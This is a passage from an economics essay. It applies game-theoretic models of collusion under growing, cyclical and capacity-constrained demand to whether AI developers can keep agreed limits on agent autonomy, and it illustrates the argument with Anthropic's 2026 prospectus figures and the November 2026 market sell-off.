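A predictable downturn can make restraint harder to sustain than an unpredictable one. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider a market that alternates predictably between high and low demand. With swings of 50% in either direction, solving their condition gives a critical discount factor of about 0.63 for two firms, compared with 0.60 for random swings of the same size. When demand is high in the alternating market, a firm knows that retaliation will begin in a period of low demand, so it has less to fear.

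AI developers who all expected demand to slump in two years might therefore have more trouble keeping their limits on agent autonomy than developers who had no idea how demand would change.

### Steady growth

A market that grows at a constant rate has no peak. Let the *growth factor*, G, be next period's demand divided by this period's, so that a market growing by 20 percent has a G of 1.2. Suppose that all three profits grow in step with demand. A developer that keeps its limits then earns C today, GC next period, G²C the period after, and so on. The value of this today is

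C + GδC + (Gδ)²C + … = C / (1 − Gδ).

A developer that deviates earns D today and a growing stream of N afterward:

D + GδN / (1 − Gδ).

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

Gδ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

This is the earlier incentive constraint with δ replaced by Gδ, the *growth-adjusted discount factor*, which is the weight of next period's profit once market growth is counted. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same substitution for two firms that compete on price.

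In the running example, where C is 10, D is 16 and N is 6, the growth-adjusted factor has to reach 0.6. A developer therefore needs a discount factor of only 0.5 in a market growing by 20 percent per period, but 0.67 in one shrinking by 10 percent. The developer with a yearly discount factor of about 0.64 can keep its limits in a flat market, but not in one that shrinks by more than about 6 percent a year.

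Growth can also make up for slow detection. If rivals take two years to notice and respond, that developer's discount factor per period is about 0.40, and its restraint fails. Growth of 22 percent a year would bring the growth-adjusted factor back to 0.6.

Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, works out the condition for firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Demand grows steadily, and in the benchmark case the cost of entry is too high for any new firm to join. With n firms, full collusion holds if

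Gδ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

| Number of firms | Growth-adjusted factor needed when firms choose quantities | Growth-adjusted factor needed when firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A firm that cheats by producing more gains less than one that cheats by cutting its price, because it can't take the whole market. The punishment is also milder, because firms that compete on quantity still make some profit after cooperation breaks down. With two firms, the milder punishment matters slightly more than the smaller gain from cheating, but with three or more the smaller gain matters more. Growth of 20 percent per period would lower the discount factor that three firms need to sustain cooperation from 0.57 to 0.48.

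Competition authorities in Europe have usually assumed that growth makes collusion harder, partly because growing markets attract new firms. Vasconcelos's benchmark excludes new entrants by design.

### What has to grow

Replacing δ with Gδ is only correct if C, D and N all grow at the same rate. For agents they might not.

Market growth sustains restraint only if it increases the profit that a deviation forfeits, C − N, and this can shrink while the market expands. Suppose C grows by 10 percent a year because cautious customers buy a few more agents, while N grows by 20 percent because most new customers want agents that work unattended. The forfeited profit is 4 today and 2.9 after three years. After six years, C is 17.7 and N is 17.9, so developers would earn more if they all dropped their limits.

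Fabra identifies a version of this problem in the original model. Haltiwanger and Harrington's result depends on a price war leaving firms with no profit, however strong demand is. If profits during a price war also rise with demand, expected growth no longer has a clear effect on the temptation to cheat.

For some uses of agents, the forfeited profit could grow faster than the market. An agent that settles a company's invoices can lose its owner much more money than one that buys groceries, and a scandal involving it would probably put off more customers. If agents handle larger payments as the market grows, dropping limits will do more damage. N then falls further below C, and growth protects restraint better than the formula implies.

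A developer's incentive to hold back also depends on its own prospects. If it expects the market to double but its share to halve, it expects no profit growth, so its G is 1. Market-wide forecasts can therefore overstate how much growth encourages smaller or weaker developers to hold back.

### When growth is expected to stop

The formula also fails when growth is very fast. If a market doubles every year and a developer's yearly discount factor is 0.64, then Gδ is about 1.3. Each future year is then worth more today than the year before it, so the total value of all future years is infinite. Vasconcelos avoids this by assuming that Gδ is below 1. A real market can't double forever, so the total depends on what developers expect to happen once growth ends.

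Suppose each developer has a discount factor of 0.55, which is too low for an all-or-nothing limit to survive in a flat market. If everyone knows the year in which growth will stop, they also know that the limit will fail from that year on. In the last year of growth, developers have no future restraint to lose by breaking the limit, so each one breaks it. They then have nothing to lose by breaking it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Growth with a known end therefore gives these developers no reason to hold back, however fast it is.

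Restraint can hold, however, when the end of growth is uncertain. Let q be the probability that growth continues for another period, and suppose that restraint collapses when growth stops. A developer that deviates today loses the benefits of future restraint only for as long as growth would have lasted, so qGδ replaces Gδ. If the market grows by 50 percent per period and growth has a 0.8 probability of continuing, qGδ is 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.66. This is above 0.6, so restraint holds until growth stops.

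Developers with a discount factor above 0.6 don't face this difficulty, because their limits can survive even in a flat market. Expected growth increases the margin.

### Phases of fast and slow growth

Real markets tend to grow quickly for some time and then slow down, and nobody can predict exactly when. In Bagwell and Staiger's *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997), demand switches at random between fast and slow growth. Colluding firms can usually sustain higher prices in fast phases if fast growth now makes fast growth next period more likely, and in slow phases if it makes slow growth next period more likely.

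Since market size doesn't enter the incentive constraint, past growth matters only as a sign of what will happen next.

The running example can illustrate this. Suppose δ is 0.6, and the market grows by 20 percent in a fast period and shrinks by 10 percent in a slow one. Measured against the current size of the market, the gain from deviating is always 6. The forfeited profit depends on how likely the current phase is to continue:

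| Probability that the next period is in the same phase | Forfeited profit in a fast phase | Forfeited profit in a slow phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

When fast and slow growth phases tend to persist, developers can sustain restraint with a comfortable margin in fast phases but almost none in slow ones. When the current phase doesn't help predict the next, the margin is the same in both. When phases tend to alternate, restraint is safer in a slow phase because developers expect growth to pick up.

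Bagwell and Staiger also find that collusive prices vary more over the cycle when phases of fast growth are expected to be short and phases of slow growth long. By this reasoning, limits on agent autonomy would be least stable in a market that grew in brief bursts between long lulls.

They then add temporary demand shocks within the longer phases, and interpret Rotemberg and Saloner's result as describing those shocks. Both effects can therefore operate in a market at the same time. A developer in the middle of a long expansion has reason to keep its limits, but it might also have an unusually good quarter because several large companies are choosing suppliers at once. The good quarter tempts it to deviate even if the expansion continues.

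This distinction makes it hard to infer anything from sales figures alone. If a developer's revenue doubles in a year, its managers have to judge how much of the increase will last, so two companies with identical sales could reach opposite conclusions about whether their agents should keep asking users for approval.

### Gasoline, aluminum and beer

Gasoline stations are a good place to look for the effect because they all sell nearly the same product and demand changes with the seasons. In *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Borenstein and Shepard (1993) used data on sales, retail prices and wholesale prices in 59 cities over 72 months to examine whether the retail margin, the difference between what stations charge for gasoline and what they pay for it, depends on what stations can expect next month.

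With current demand and wholesale prices held constant, a 10 percent increase in expected demand next month is associated with a margin about 3.7 percent higher this month. Testing Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory requires this kind of comparison, between periods with the same current demand but different future demand.

Borenstein and Shepard apply the same logic to costs. If the wholesale price is about to rise, future collusive profits will be lower, so stations have less to lose by cutting their prices now. They find that a 10 percent higher wholesale price next month goes with a margin about 3.7 percent lower this month. This result helps rule out an explanation based on inventories. A station that expects to pay more for its next delivery has a reason to hold on to the gasoline it has and charge more for it, which would raise the margin.

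The effect is modest, and the stations could not have sustained it without watching each other closely. They post their prices on large signs and can change them within a day. Limits on agents are less visible, so developers may take much longer to notice when a rival loosens one.

In *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, Rosenbaum and Yang tested the theory on the US aluminum industry by examining whether current prices and margins rise when firms expect stronger demand. They tried several assumptions about how past demand shapes those expectations and found support for the theory. However, Fabra lists aluminum among the industries with tight capacity constraints, which can reverse the theory's prediction, so the industry is an awkward test.

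Gallet and Euzent's *The Business Cycle And Competition In The U.S. Brewing Industry* found that brewers competed harder when they could expect lower industry profits in future, as Haltiwanger and Harrington would predict. Brewers also competed harder when current demand was low and after large negative shocks to demand, which is the opposite of what Rotemberg and Saloner would predict.

Evidence from cartel cases would be harder to interpret. *Boom, bust, and collusion* (Fruits, 2019) discusses a working paper by Hashmat Khan and Matthew Strathearn. In their model, firms collude more often when demand is increasing, so authorities should discover more cartels in booms. Fruits considers it reasonable to expect more collusion in booms. But the number of cartels discovered is an imperfect measure of how many exist. A cartel may be most likely to come to light when it is falling apart and a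 disgruntled member has a reason to report the others. A rise in discoveries could then mean that collusion was getting harder.

These studies all concern mature industries where demand rises and falls by moderate amounts. None covers a new market that is multiplying in size, the situation where the theory would matter most for AI agents.

### An experiment that points the other way

Abbink and Brandts (2009) tested the effect of growth directly in *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*. Pairs of participants acted as two firms competing on price. Demand grew at a constant rate for some pairs and shrank at a constant rate for others. One market was the other in reverse, so total demand was the same in both. The experimenters also designed demand so that the best collusive price was obvious.

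The theory predicts more collusion in the growing market. Abbink and Brandts found significantly more in the shrinking one.

They suggest that the prospect of rapidly disappearing profits discouraged participants from undercutting each other. People who can see that their opportunities are running out may be less willing to waste the remaining ones on a price war. This is a conjecture, since the experiment compared how much people colluded but didn't test why. It is plausible, but the standard model includes no such effect, because a shrinking future matters to a firm in that model only by giving it less to lose.

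The timing of profits may also have affected the results. Because the two markets were exact reverses of each other, both had to end. The largest profits came last in the growing market, when few rounds remained for a rival to retaliate, and first in the shrinking market, when the whole game lay ahead. If participants had the end in mind, those in the growing market faced the greatest temptation when the threat of punishment was weakest. On that reading, the experiment contradicts the prediction for growth that continues indefinitely but is weaker evidence about the underlying logic, because a known end also undermines cooperation in theory.

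Both explanations suggest that growth may not sustain restraint on agents. If the first is right, people don't weigh future profits as the theory requires, and growth may make them careless. If the second is right, growth helps only while developers expect much more of it.

The gasoline results are better evidence on whether firms respond to expected demand at all, because they come from businesses with real money at stake over six years. The experiment is a better test of sustained growth, since gasoline demand mostly moves up and down. It is reasonable to conclude that firms hold prices up when they expect stronger demand the next month, but that there is still no good evidence that a long expansion makes cooperation safer.

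### A much larger market ahead

In theory, the incentive for restraint is strongest when the market is small compared with what it will become. The developer in the earlier example has a yearly discount factor of 0.64, and its rivals need a year to respond. If it expects the market for agents to double in each of the next three years and then level off, with C, D and N all growing in proportion, restraint can survive even though the end of growth is known, because the developer's discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint in the flat market that follows.

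The table shows what this developer gains and forfeits by deviating, measured against the size of the market at the time:

| Doublings still to come | Gain from deviating | Forfeited future profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 34 |
| 2 | 6 | 23 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 | 6 | 7 |

If demand is expected to double three times, a developer that gives up its limits loses nearly six times what it gains. The same developer would give them up if current demand were just 17 percent above its expected future level. Its patience and its rivals are the same in both cases, and only its demand forecast differs.

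The margin narrows each year even if nothing goes wrong, because fewer doublings remain. Once growth ends, the forfeited profit is only slightly larger than the gain, and an expected decline of more than about 6 percent a year would end restraint. Limits that developers kept easily through years of rapid growth could fail soon after the market matures.

In the early years, however, a developer that lets its agents act without approval wins extra customers in a market one-eighth of its eventual size. Its rivals respond by dropping their own limits, and all of them then sell unrestrained agents in the years when accidents would lose them the most business.

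## Whether the agent market is in a boom or still at the start of its growth

The two theories look like rivals, but one condition covers both. A developer weighs what it gains by deviating at today's demand against what it forfeits at every later level of demand. Let θ₀ be demand today and θ₁, θ₂ and so on the demand it expects in later periods. If profits rise and fall in step with demand, and restraint would hold in later periods too, the developer holds back when

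(D − C) × θ₀ ≤ (C − N) × (δθ₁ + δ²θ₂ + δ³θ₃ + …).

As long as restraint pays, so that C − N is positive, this rearranges to

(δθ₁ + δ²θ₂ + δ³θ₃ + …) / θ₀ ≥ (D − C) / (C − N).

The left side is the discounted value of expected future demand as a multiple of today's demand. The right side is 6 / 4 = 1.5 in the running example. For the developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64, whose rivals need a year to respond, the multiple depends on its forecast:

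| What the developer expects | Discounted future demand as a multiple of today's | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand falls by 20 percent next year and stays there | 1.4 | No |
| Demand shrinks by 10 percent every year | 1.3 | No |
| Demand stays the same | 1.75 | Yes |
| Demand grows by 20 percent every year | 3.2 | Yes |
| Demand doubles three times, then levels off | 8.6 | Yes |

Rotemberg and Saloner's booms belong in the first row because, as Fabra observes, firms in such booms expect demand to fall. For the developer in the table, the earlier cutoff, where current demand is 17 percent above expected future demand, is equivalent to a lasting fall of 14 percent. Haltiwanger and Harrington's firms can foresee the fall years ahead, but they respond to the same multiple.

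Even a huge market that has grown tenfold in a year is not in the kind of boom that makes developers abandon restraint, as long as they expect it to be larger still next year. Whether the agent market is in such a boom therefore depends on how developers expect their sales to change.

### Anthropic's accounts

Most agent developers publish little about their sales, but Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In 2026 it took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent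 in the third. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited figures for later quarters, so the 2026 numbers come with less assurance than the earlier ones.

Press reports more often quote a *run rate*, the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, which is growth of 39 percent a month. Run rates are unaudited, and Anthropic left the figure blank in its first prospectus, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) noted. The $47 billion figure looks sound, because second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, which means growth had slowed by then to about 14 percent a month.

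Adoption has grown about as fast as revenue. More than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Most of the growth seems to have come from these customers buying more.

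Over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, so growth among them will have to come mostly from heavier use. There is plenty of room for that outside programming. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Claude's enterprise plan who doesn't write code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

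### How much of it is agents

These totals include more than agent revenue. They combine Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent, its office agent Claude Cowork and everything that other companies build on its models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes most of the money as payment for use, measured in units of text processed. Customers pay this way whether they are summarizing documents or running an agent overnight.

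The only separate revenue figures for agents are for Claude Code, and they come from investment research rather than audited accounts. inter.capital, an investor site, puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, and PitchBook (2026) also gives $2.5 billion. Those figures imply growth of roughly 36 percent a month, close to the whole company's pace at the time. Claude Code would have brought in about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. Agents' true share must have been higher, because many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

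Some of the demand may not last. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. These probably include rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic is trying to stop. If all of this revenue disappeared and the rest stayed level, the developer in the table would still hold back, since it can tolerate a fall of 14 percent.

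Losing the largest customers would be worse. Five of them account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that many large clients have no long-term contract. This makes future demand less certain. It also makes deviation more tempting and raises D, because a rival that let its agents act without approval could win such a client within weeks.

The growth factor in the model applies to profit, not revenue. Anthropic's sales rose by almost half in the third quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. It paid more for computing power bought at short notice, and it booked $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. By that measure, its profit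 grew by roughly 15 percent, about a third as fast as revenue.

Nolan also sees a hint of price competition. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Falling prices can enlarge the market for agents while leaving each developer with less profit to lose.

### What the forecasts imply

Past growth was not necessarily expected at the time. In December 2025, Anthropic forecast a run rate of around $26 billion for 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). By the third quarter, its actual run rate was 2.6 times that.

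Two developers could interpret this surprise differently. If one took $26 billion as the normal level of demand and the rest as a temporary surge, it would be in a Rotemberg and Saloner boom and, in the running example, would need a discount factor of about 0.8 to keep its limits. If the other concluded that its forecast had been too low, it would also raise its estimate for every later year. The surprise would then leave its incentive to hold back unchanged, or strengthen it if the developer also expected faster growth.

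Anthropic's share price gives some idea of which view investors favor, because a company's value is the discounted value of the profits they expect. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | Annualized revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
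|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $300 billion (reported target for a funding round) | $9 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion (private funding round) | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1,500 billion (public offering) | $68 billion | 22 |

The valuation rose fivefold while revenue rose about sevenfold. The valuation would hardly have moved if investors had thought the surge was temporary, and it would have risen as much as revenue if they had thought the surge was permanent and expected as much further growth as before. Investors seem to have treated most of the surge as lasting but expected slower growth afterward, although higher interest rates or thinner margins could also explain the lower ratio of valuation to revenue.

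Investors still expect a great deal of growth. If they wanted a 10 percent return, they would value a company whose profits never changed at ten times its yearly profit. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 150 times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. That multiple is evidence about the size of the future market, and perhaps about Anthropic's prospects of taking a larger share of it. It is not evidence about C − N, since investors would pay for future profits whether or not developers kept their limits.

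Forecasts from people in the industry are also high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would end that year with $20 billion in annualized revenue and reach "hundreds of billions by 2030", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). Reaching even $200 billion would require growth of about 58 percent a year. Altman has an interest in making high forecasts, and these cover all of OpenAI's products, not only agents.

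There are also forecasts of a slowdown. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", though almost every prospectus includes a warning like this. The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic has no chance of meeting its financial projections. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and disagrees, calling the projections modest in many ways. Thezvi blames Anthropic's weak third quarter on models that customers disliked and a strong model from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, Anthropic lost market share to rivals while the market was still growing quickly, and its accounts understate the growth of demand for agents.

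In the model, slower growth and shrinking demand have very different effects. A developer that expects growth to fall from 47 percent a quarter to 10 percent still expects a bigger market next year. Even the pessimists among these forecasters don't predict that customers will buy fewer agents than they do now. On this evidence the market is still in its growth phase, though a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 2.6 in one direction could be badly wrong in the other.

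### How likely an end can be before restraint fails

If all developers know when growth will stop, and they are too impatient to keep an all-or-nothing limit in the flat market that follows, the limit fails from the start. It can hold if they are uncertain enough about when growth will stop. The calculation below estimates how uncertain they must be. It extends the standard model and does not come from a published source.

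Let h be the probability, in each period, that growth stops before the next one, and suppose again that restraint collapses when it does. Growth then continues with probability 1 − h, so restraint holds in the meantime if

(1 − h) × G × δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With a growth factor of G = 1.5, a discount factor of δ = 0.55 and the standard payoffs, developers can sustain restraint only if (1 − h) × 0.825 is at least 0.6, where h is the chance that growth ends in each period. Restraint therefore fails once h exceeds about 27 percent. At that threshold, developers expect an average of 2.7 more periods of growth.

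The table gives the highest h at which restraint can last. The second column is for developers who could not keep their limits in a flat market. The third is for developers who could, so its figures apply only if growth ends in a slump deep enough to break their restraint.

| Growth per period | Highest h at δ = 0.55 | Highest h at δ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 9 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 37 percent |
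| 100 percent | 45 percent | 53 percent |

Fast growth can sustain restraint even when there is a high chance that the growth will end soon, but how quickly rivals notice a deviation matters at least as much. For example, the developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64 might see its profits grow by 15 percent a quarter, as Anthropic's did by the adjusted measure. If rivals respond to a deviation within a quarter, the developer can maintain restraint with up to a 42 percent chance each quarter that growth will end in a slump. If they need a year, that limit falls to 14 percent.

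Restraint can also fail while sales are still rising. Suppose developers with a discount factor of 0.55, in a market growing by 50 percent a period, estimate h at 20 percent, and bad news then raises their estimate to 30 percent. They give up their limits on agent autonomy at once, even though sales have not fallen.

A constant h is a generous assumption, because markets mature and the end of growth becomes more likely with time. Suppose all these developers know that h will rise above 27 percent in 2029 and stay there. They then can't sustain restraint from 2029 on, so a developer that deviates in 2028 has no future restraint to lose. Restraint therefore fails in 2028 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. The result is the same as when everyone knows the date on which growth will stop, even though the date here is uncertain.

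In practice developers would disagree about when the market will mature. The argument holds only if each of them is sure of the year and sure that the others are too. Developers who were so wrong about 2026 have no reason to be sure about 2029. A wide spread of forecasts may help sustain restraint more than a confident consensus that growth will last until a particular year. The argument also does not apply to patient developers, as long as the market settles at a plateau after it stops growing.

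### The sell-off of November 2026

Investors' confidence in AI fell sharply just before Anthropic's listing. On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. A fund that tracks chipmakers lost 12 percent the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026). Shares fell again on November 16. Financial Express' *Wall Street reels from AI selloff as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic IPO loom* (2026) reports that the main index of chip companies was by then up 43 percent for the year, compared with about 107 percent in mid-June. The index had therefore fallen 31 percent from its June level.

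AI stocks fell even though the chipmaker AMD had just announced that revenue from its data center business had more than doubled. Investors worried about rising interest rates, companies' debt growing faster than their revenue, and new limits on construction. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the fall to the US midterm elections, in which voters backed restrictions on data centers.

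In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a boom is dangerous when sales are high now but future sales are in doubt. Share prices fall when investors expect lower profits or discount the same profits more heavily. Either change reduces what a developer loses by deviating, so the share price is a rough guide to the incentive constraint even when it is unclear which change moved it.

A 31 percent cut in the value of the future would end restraint by the developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64 if it expects a flat market. It would gain 6 and forfeit 7 by deviating, so a cut half that size would be enough. If it expects demand to double three times, it would forfeit 34 and would still hold back after a cut of 80 percent.

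But chip shares are a poor measure of agent demand. They depend on how many data centers get built, and customers could keep buying agents even if construction slowed. Restrictions on construction limit the supply of computing power more than the demand for it, which has separate effects on developers' restraint.

Valuations also changed quickly. In the run-up to the listing, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Two weeks after the November 5 sell-off, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed. They opened at $111.50 and then slipped to about $99, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. Analysts' estimates of a share's value ranged from $92 to a two-year target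 of $155. These swings don't establish whether a bust is coming. But if developers' expectations swing nearly as much as these prices, developers who expect modest growth may have an incentive to hold back one week and none the next.

### Dearer capital

A bust usually makes money more expensive for the firms it hits, which lowers δ at the same time as G. Most models of collusion treat the discount factor as fixed. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, lets it change at random from period to period, as interest rates do. At the start of each period, firms learn how heavily they will discount the next period's profit, and then set their prices. Undercutting leads to a permanent price war. If there are n firms, the most that each can earn when the discount factor is δ is the smaller of its share of the monopoly profit and

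[δ / ((n − 1)(1 − average δ))] × (average collusive profit).

When interest rates are high, the discount factor δ is low, so the threat of a price war deters cheating less, and firms have to lower their prices to remove the temptation to cheat. More surprisingly, Dal Bó finds that volatility in the discount factor makes collusion harder even if its average stays the same.

Suppose two firms would each earn 10 per period under full collusion. If δ is always 0.55, which is above the two-firm threshold of 0.5, they earn 10 in every period. If δ is instead 0.35 or 0.75 with equal probability, they can sustain only about 6.4 each when it is 0.35. When it is 0.75, the threat is strong enough to support more than 10, but they still earn 10 because no price earns more than the monopoly price. Their average profit falls to 8.2. This gives them less to lose by cheating, which lowers the profit they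 can sustain when δ is 0.35.

Unlike high demand, a high discount factor helps collusion whether it comes today or later. Dal Bó also mentions a study by Rotemberg and the economist Michael Woodford in which high interest rates went with low markups across the economy, as his own model would predict. But patience can weaken collusion where customers rarely switch suppliers, because a patient firm may cut its price now to win buyers it can profit from later. A patient agent developer might drop its approval steps for the same reason.

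For agent developers, the interest rate alone matters less than one might expect. The developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64 pays 10 percent interest and has a 70 percent chance of surviving the year. A lasting rise in its interest rate to about 17 percent would lower its discount factor to 0.6, where restraint fails in a flat market. If it expected the rise to last only a year, the rate could reach about 28 percent before restraint failed, because its discount factor would then return to 0.64. But a drop in its chance of survival from 70 percent to 66 percent would do as much harm as the lasting rise to 17 percent. Dal Bó notes that the discount factor should also include the risk of a product becoming obsolete. In a market where a new model can make an old one unsellable within months, that risk may be far larger than the cost of borrowing.

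Small changes can also end restraint when they combine. Restraint barely holds if this developer expects its market to shrink by 5 percent a year, and it also holds if the developer's interest rate rises from 10 to 12 percent in a flat market. If both happen, the growth-adjusted discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7 / 1.12, or about 0.59, and restraint fails.

Anthropic is a long way from that position. According to thezvi, its riskier debt yields about 8.5 percent, which would put its discount factor at 0.92 if its survival were certain. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its founders are also partly insulated from shareholders who want quick returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they control has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic is committed to balancing profit against a public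 purpose. Developers that depend on raising new money every year have neither protection, so in a bust they have the strongest reason to let their agents do more.

Even so, Anthropic has staked a great deal on growth. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments this large show that its managers expect a much larger market, which in theory gives them a reason to keep limits on their agents. But they are also fixed costs of the kind that made Bernhardt and Rastad's cartel members desperate when demand fell. If growth stopped, Anthropic would still owe the money and would find it much harder to turn away customers who wanted fewer approval steps.

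## Whether scarce computing power reverses the prediction

In most of the models so far, a firm can serve every customer it wins. AI developers often can't, because running an agent takes chips and electricity that are in short supply. Anthropic has said that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (computing power), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

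A shortage lowers both sides of the incentive constraint. A developer whose chips are all in use can't serve the customers it would win by deviating, so it gains little. It also loses little when its rivals drop their limits in response, because their chips are in use too and they can't take many of its customers.

### Idle capacity as temptation and as threat

Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, added capacity limits to Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Two firms choose their capacity before they know how strong demand will be, then observe demand and set prices. If demand is strong enough to use all of both firms' capacity at the collusive price, neither gains by undercutting the other. Collusion breaks down when demand is weak and capacity is idle. If only a little is idle, the firms lower their prices together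 and keep their market shares. If a lot is idle, they may undercut each other, and their shares become unstable.

Laboratory markets also suggest that idle capacity makes competition fiercer. In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, Normann and Fonseca found that prices fell as capacity rose, with the number of firms held constant.

In Staiger and Wolak's model, today's demand does not help predict tomorrow's. Fabra objects that the model therefore leaves out how capacity limits weaken future punishment. She instead adds fixed capacity to Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, in which demand follows a predictable cycle. She finds, as they did, that firms find it hardest to collude when demand is falling if capacity is plentiful, but that collusion is hardest when demand is rising if capacity is tight enough.

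Suppose two firms have no production costs and each buyer will pay up to 1 for one unit. There are 80 buyers today, and there will be 110 in every later period. If the firms collude, they charge 1 and split the buyers equally, so each earns 40 now and 55 in each later period.

With ample capacity, a firm that slightly undercuts its rival sells to all 80 buyers and gains 40. The rival can then punish it by charging nothing and serving everyone, so the firm that undercut loses 55 in every later period. Collusion holds if 40 ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × 55, which requires δ to be at least about 0.42.

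Now suppose each firm can produce only 60 units. This limit reduces the gain from undercutting to 20, because sales rise only from 40 to 60, but it weakens the punishment much more. Even if the rival charges nothing, it can serve only 60 of the 110 buyers, and the other 50 will still pay the cheater the full price. The cheater can therefore guarantee itself 50 per period, only 5 less than it would earn by colluding. For a loss of 5 per period to offset a gain of 20, δ has to be at least 0.80.

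If demand instead falls from 110 to a lasting 80, the same steps give the opposite ranking:

| Demand | Capacity of each firm | Gain from cheating now | Loss in each later period | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 80 to 110 | Ample | 80 − 40 = 40 | 55 − 0 = 55 | 0.42 |
| Rises from 80 to 110 | 60 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 55 − 50 = 5 | 0.80 |
| Falls from 110 to 80 | Ample | 110 − 55 = 55 | 40 − 0 = 40 | 0.58 |
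| Falls from 110 to 80 | 60 | 60 − 55 = 5 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 0.20 |

When each firm can make 60 units, a firm cheats by using its idle capacity, and its rival punishes it by doing the same. Each firm has 20 units of idle capacity when demand is 80 but only 5 when demand is 110. Collusion is therefore hardest when firms have spare capacity today and expect to be nearly full tomorrow. If each firm could make only 55 units, neither would have idle capacity to punish cheating after demand rose, so no discount factor would be high enough to prevent cheating before the rise.

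These thresholds apply only before demand changes. Once demand has settled, the firms need a δ of 0.5 in all four cases. A firm with a δ of 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.20 in the last row but still cheats before demand falls, because it foresees that collusion will fail afterward.

The ranking can reverse even when capacity isn't very tight. In this example, rising demand becomes the more dangerous phase once each firm has fewer than 95 units, although the two firms together could still serve far more than 110 buyers. A firm can punish a cheating rival at full strength only if it can serve the whole market alone. Fabra's own numerical examples use smoother cycles, in which the industry would sell 100 units at the monopoly price when demand peaks. In those examples, the ranking reversed at capacities between about 45 and 81 units per firm, depending on the shape of the cycle and of demand.

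### Capacity that firms choose

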